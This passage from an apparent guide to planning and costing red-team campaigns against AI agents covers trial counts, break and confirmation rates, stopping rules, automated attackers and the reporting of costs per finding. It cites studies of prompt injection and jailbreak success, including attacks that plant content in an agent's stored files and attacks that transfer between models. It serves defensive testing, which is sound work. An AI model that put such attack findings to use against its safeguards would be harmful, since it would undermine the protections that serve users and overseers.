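A written definition of a finding might require that the agent completes the forbidden action and that the attack works in at least 5 of 10 reruns. It also needs a rule for duplicates, such as counting two attacks as one finding if the same fix would stop both. Only the developer's engineers can judge whether two attacks share a fix, so the organiser should ask for some of their time in advance.

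### Run a timed pilot

The pilot should use the real environment and the people who will do the testing. They time each step separately (writing, waiting, reading and resetting) and record the model bill for every trial, because these figures are hard to reconstruct later. Jain and colleagues had to estimate their resource use from logs and prompt text because they had no record of each call's cost or response time.

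Fifteen trials give only a rough average. If individual trials typically differ from a half-hour mean by about 20 minutes, the average of 15 is uncertain by about 10 minutes in either direction. Over 400 trials at $100 an hour, an error of 10 minutes per trial changes the total by about $6,700. The first few trials will probably be slow while the testers learn the interface, so it makes sense to look at them separately.

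A pilot of 15 trials is too small to estimate the break rate. If 3 per cent of trials end in a break, 15 trials will contain none 63 per cent of the time. If the pilot finds no breaks, a tester can still time a confirmation by rerunning and writing up a known attack on an older version of the agent.

### Work out the total

The following budget is illustrative. None of its figures comes from a real campaign.

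| Term | Value | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up (S) | $20,000 | Quotes and engineers' estimates, including containment |
| Trials (n) | 400 | The organiser's choice |
| Tester-hours per trial (t) | 0.5 | Pilot |
| Cost of a tester-hour (w) | $100 | Contract or payroll |
| Run cost per trial (r) | $3 | Model bill from the pilot |
| Breaks to check (b) | 12 | A break rate of 3 per cent, close to the competition averages |
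| Hours per check (v) | 2 | Timed confirmation of a known attack |
| Findings (F) | 6 | Assumes that half of the breaks are distinct and reproducible |

- Trials: 400 × (0.5 × $100 + $3) = $21,200
- Checking: 12 × 2 × $100 = $2,400
- Total with set-up: $20,000 + $21,200 + $2,400 = $43,600
- Cost per finding: $43,600 / 6 = $7,267

The total cost is much easier to predict than the cost per finding. Even if the 3 per cent rate is exactly right and the trials are independent, the number of breaks will vary by chance, falling between 6 and 18 about 95 per cent of the time. If half of them are distinct, 6 breaks would bring the total to $42,400, or $14,133 per finding, and 18 would bring it to $44,800, or $4,978 per finding. An organiser can reasonably promise a client the total, but should give the cost per finding as a range.

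### Change one input at a time

The next table changes a single assumption in each row and leaves the rest of the budget alone.

| Change | Total | Findings | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $43,600 | 6 | $7,267 |
| Trials take 0.25 hours | $33,600 | 6 | $5,600 |
| Four campaigns share the environment | $28,600 | 6 | $4,767 |
| Testers get 2 breaks, both distinct | $41,600 | 2 | $20,800 |
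| Each run costs $6 | $44,800 | 6 | $7,467 |
| Each check takes 4 hours | $46,000 | 6 | $7,667 |
| Only 3 of the 12 breaks are distinct | $43,600 | 3 | $14,533 |

Doubling the model bill or the checking time hardly changes the cost per finding here. The number of findings affects it most, and the organiser has the least control over that number. If the campaign produces two breaks, the total cost falls by $2,000 and the cost per finding nearly triples, although the agent may simply be better defended.

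Sharing the environment gives the lowest figure in the table, but somebody still has to pay the full $20,000 before the first campaign. If the other three campaigns never take place, the cost per finding goes back to $7,267.

The saving from shorter trials depends on hurried testers finding just as much. If they got only 8 breaks and 4 findings because they spent less time thinking, the total would be $32,800, or $8,200 per finding, which is worse than the original plan. It is safer to cut the time testers spend waiting or resetting than the time they spend on the attack.

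### Set the number of trials

A small campaign can easily miss a real weakness. If each trial independently has the same chance p of breaking the agent, the chance that all n trials fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True break rate | 50 trials | 100 trials | 200 trials | 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 37% | 13% |

Fifty trials are a weak test even of an agent that breaks in 3 per cent of trials. If the agent breaks in only 0.5 per cent, about one campaign in eight would still find nothing after 400 trials, and the organiser would have spent $41,200 on set-up and testing.

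Human trials are not independent, partly because weaknesses cluster, so the table is only a rough guide. Suppose one scenario in ten breaks 30 per cent of the time and the other nine never break, which still averages 3 per cent. Fifty trials spread evenly across all ten would find nothing 17 per cent of the time. Ten trials in each of five randomly chosen scenarios would find nothing 51 per cent of the time, because half the time the weak scenario would not be among the five.

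Testers also learn from failed attempts, which is a reason not to spread the trials too thinly. Jain and colleagues compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies with attackers that could not. With up to 15 attempts each, attackers with this feedback won 13 of 36 contests and those without it won none of 36. In their main experiment, the success rate was at most 1 per cent for any target on the first attempt, but it reached 7.9 to 16.8 per cent within 15 attempts and was still rising at the fifteenth.

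These attackers were language models, and people may learn faster or give up sooner. Still, the results support giving one tester consecutive trials on each scenario. Twenty scenarios with 20 trials each would be a sensible use of the 400 trials.

### Reserve hours for confirmation

In the worked budget, checking takes 24 hours if there are 12 breaks and 36 hours if there are 18. Reserving 36 hours instead of 24 adds $1,200. Without that reserve, a campaign that found 18 breaks could run out of money with a third of them unchecked, and the organiser would be tempted to report those as findings anyway.

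Some breaks won't work again when checked. Jain and colleagues replayed the attacks from 62 successful contests three times each against the original target, and 125 of the 186 replays succeeded. At that rate, about 8 of the 12 breaks in the worked budget would work again on a single rerun.

People also need to review the evidence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't merely fooled the scoring system.

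Checking breaks within a day or two is better than leaving them all to the end. Testers then learn early when two successes share a cause, and can use the remaining trials elsewhere. It also means that reruns use the same version of the agent as the original trials.

### Decide when to stop

Every campaign needs a spending limit, which is the simplest stopping rule. A limit on each scenario is also useful, so that one difficult target doesn't use up the whole budget. The organiser may also want to stop early if new findings become rare, but that rule needs some care.

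In the worked budget, testers make 1.5 findings per 100 trials. At that rate, 100 trials would produce no findings 22 per cent of the time by chance, so stopping after 100 fruitless trials would be hasty. The chance of no findings drops to about 5 per cent with 200 trials, but those trials cost $10,600. The organiser has to decide beforehand whether one more finding would be worth that much. The actual rate will probably fall during the campaign, because testers tend to find the easier weaknesses first.

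Automated searches show the same decline. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a program that writes and improves attacks, and tested it on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. The program found 47 vulnerabilities with a limit of 1,000 attack prompts and only 49 with a limit of 2,000.

Deciding mid-campaign when to stop also distorts the cost per finding. A team that stops right after a finding, or after a lucky week, will usually report a lower cost than a team that completes its planned trials. If the organiser stops early, the report should give the reason and the planned number of trials.

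### What automated attackers cost

Automated attackers are very cheap per trial, but most published cost claims come from the tools' developers and leave out much of the labour.

In the fastest reported campaign, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) ran 7,727 trials in about three hours, as described in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. They work at Dreadnode, which makes the tool they used. An operator described the goals in ordinary language, and the tool chose and ran the attacks. The target, Llama Scout, was a chat model with no tools to misuse, so the speed is a poor guide to testing an agent that needs 20 minutes for each task. Dheekonda and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare the tool's choices with those of expert testers.

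The headline success rate of 85 per cent needs even more caution, because it includes attacks that the model refused. The tool recorded 573 "findings" from 674 attacks on 68 goals, which gives the 85 per cent. But only 401 attacks (59.5 per cent) fully succeeded and 20 partly succeeded. The model refused the other 253, so at least 152 of the findings must be refusals.

The automated run's three hours also include little human checking. At the two hours per break assumed in the worked budget, confirming the 401 full successes would take 802 hours and cost $80,200. A team would group similar results and check a sample instead, but even five minutes on each of the 401 would take 33 hours, 11 times as long as the run itself.

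Wei and colleagues report that their own program cost an average of $12.50 per vulnerability, which covers model calls and computing but not the experts who validated the results. Adding one hour of an expert's time per vulnerability, at $100 an hour, would raise the cost to $112.50. The average also doesn't reflect declining returns. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of prompts, the second thousand prompts cost about $294 for each additional vulnerability.

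They also estimate that the program saves 3.9 hours of human labour per vulnerability compared with expert testing. In their comparison, three experts found 12 vulnerabilities and the program found 47, using the same number of queries. Matching the number of queries favours the program, because a person is limited mainly by time. The ratio of 47 to 12 is also 3.9, which may be a coincidence. The main target was again a language model rather than a deployed agent.

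AutoRedClaw's generation cost of at most $0.10 per successful attack is more relevant because the system tests working agents, though only with simulated applications. After generating 1,500 cases, Li and colleagues found 20.1 per cent usable when the attack had to get into the agent's stored files from outside, and 46.1 per cent when it was already in them.

Generating the attacks costs the least. Li and colleagues selected 330 cases for a benchmark. Generating that many at $0.10 each would cost $33, and running them once on a new agent at $3 a run would cost $990. If half succeeded and a person spent two hours checking each success at $100 an hour, the checking would cost $33,000. The benchmark's automatic checks of files and application records should greatly reduce that cost, but a person still has to sort the successes into distinct weaknesses.

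### People and automated attackers on the same targets

Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting results on whether people or automated attacks find more. Nasr and colleagues tested both against the same defences. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The human result pools the work of more than 500 people, so it is better evidence of what a crowd can find than of what one hired tester would. At $100 an hour, even one hour from each participant would have cost over $50,000. Two of the authors are from HackAPrompt, which runs competitions of this kind.

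The newer result favours automation. OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded far more often than people did on scenarios from the late-2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) caution in *GPT-Red* that this doesn't make it better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not generate. Training GPT-Red also took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. Wallace and colleagues give no dollar cost per finding, and few organisers could afford to train such a model.

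An ordinary model may be good enough for part of the work. In the same test, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without trying it first, and did better when it could practise on the target. On a separate set of ten data-theft tasks, it did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), a study with authors from Dreadnode, found that attempts to solve security puzzles succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time with some automation and 47.6 per cent of the time without it. But the participants chose their own methods, and only 3 to 5 per cent used automation. Those who did may have been better programmers, or may have automated the puzzles that suited it, so the gap doesn't show how much automation would help an average tester.

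*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) compares solving times for people and models. One puzzle took people 195.2 hours, while the three models that solved it took between 0.7 and 2.6 minutes. Another, which five people and none of the listed models solved, took people 2,439.9 hours. That is more than 100 days of continuous work, so the human times almost certainly include time when nobody was working and cannot be used as tester-hours.

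### Which trials to hand over

Software is well suited to trials with a fixed scenario, a harmful action that a program can recognise, and an environment that resets itself. These include reruns of known breaks, retests after a fix, and small variations on an attack to see how widely it works. People are more useful for exploring an unfamiliar agent, thinking of harms nobody has listed, and judging whether an odd result matters. People should also run trials on live accounts, because they can stop when something unexpected happens.

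Jain and colleagues point out that attacker models sometimes refuse to write an attack, so human testers can pursue strategies that the models won't. Three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single model, but they used three times as many contests.

Replaying old attacks is a cheap first test of a new agent, but if they all fail, that is only weak evidence that the agent is secure. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against models other than the original target, only 44 of 372 replays worked. Success also depended on the direction of transfer. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

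The price of a run limits the use of automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues describe one well-known automated method that uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a single short attack. This would cost $2,560 at one cent a query, but $768,000 against a live agent at $3 a run. Automated methods that need many attempts are therefore practical only on prefilled transcripts or other very cheap trials.

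An organiser can compare automation with buying more manual trials. Suppose automation takes 40 hours of engineering ($4,000) and 2,000 runs at $3 each ($6,000). In the worked budget, each additional finding from testers costs about $3,933 once the environment exists, so the same $10,000 would buy two or three more. Automation is the better purchase if it adds at least three findings that the testers would have missed, though it would need to add more if its breaks take long to check.

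A reasonable order is to run the automated attacks first and then have people concentrate on the scenarios where those attacks failed. The report should total the two sets of results separately. If it combined 2,000 automated trials with 400 manual ones, readers couldn't work out the yield of either.

### Publish the denominators

In the example campaign, 400 manual trials in 20 scenarios took 200 tester-hours and produced 12 breaks and, after 24 hours of checking, 6 findings. Set-up cost $20,000. These figures give a reader most of what they need, but the report should also include the model version, the definition of a finding and the rule for duplicates.

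A budget that leaves out unpaid work can make the same campaign look far cheaper. The third row of the table assumes that volunteers or staff working unpaid overtime did half of the 200 hours of testing.

| Error in the report | Calculation | Reported cost per finding |
|---|---|---|
| None | $43,600 / 6 | $7,267 |
| Leaves out set-up | $23,600 / 6 | $3,933 |
| Leaves out 100 unpaid hours | $33,600 / 6 | $5,600 |
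| Counts duplicates and unconfirmed breaks | $43,600 / 12 | $3,633 |
| Makes all three errors | $13,600 / 12 | $1,133 |

A careful reader can often spot these errors. If the number of findings equals the number of breaks, the team probably didn't remove duplicates or rerun the attacks. A cost that is an exact multiple of the hourly wage probably leaves out the environment and the model bill. Dividing the hours by the trials can reveal missing hours. If a report lists 400 manual trials in 20 hours, that is three minutes a trial, so either software did some of the work or someone's hours were left out.

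Seeking out cheap findings is harder to detect because every number in the report may be correct. Suppose the testers spend 100 of the 400 trials on trivial failures, which produce 8 trivial findings, and the other 300 trials produce 8 breaks and 4 serious findings. With 16 breaks to check, the total is $44,400, or $3,700 per finding, about half the original figure. But if all 6 findings in the original plan were serious, the cost per serious finding has risen from $7,267 to $11,100. A list of findings by severity, with the number of trials spent on each scenario, would show the change.
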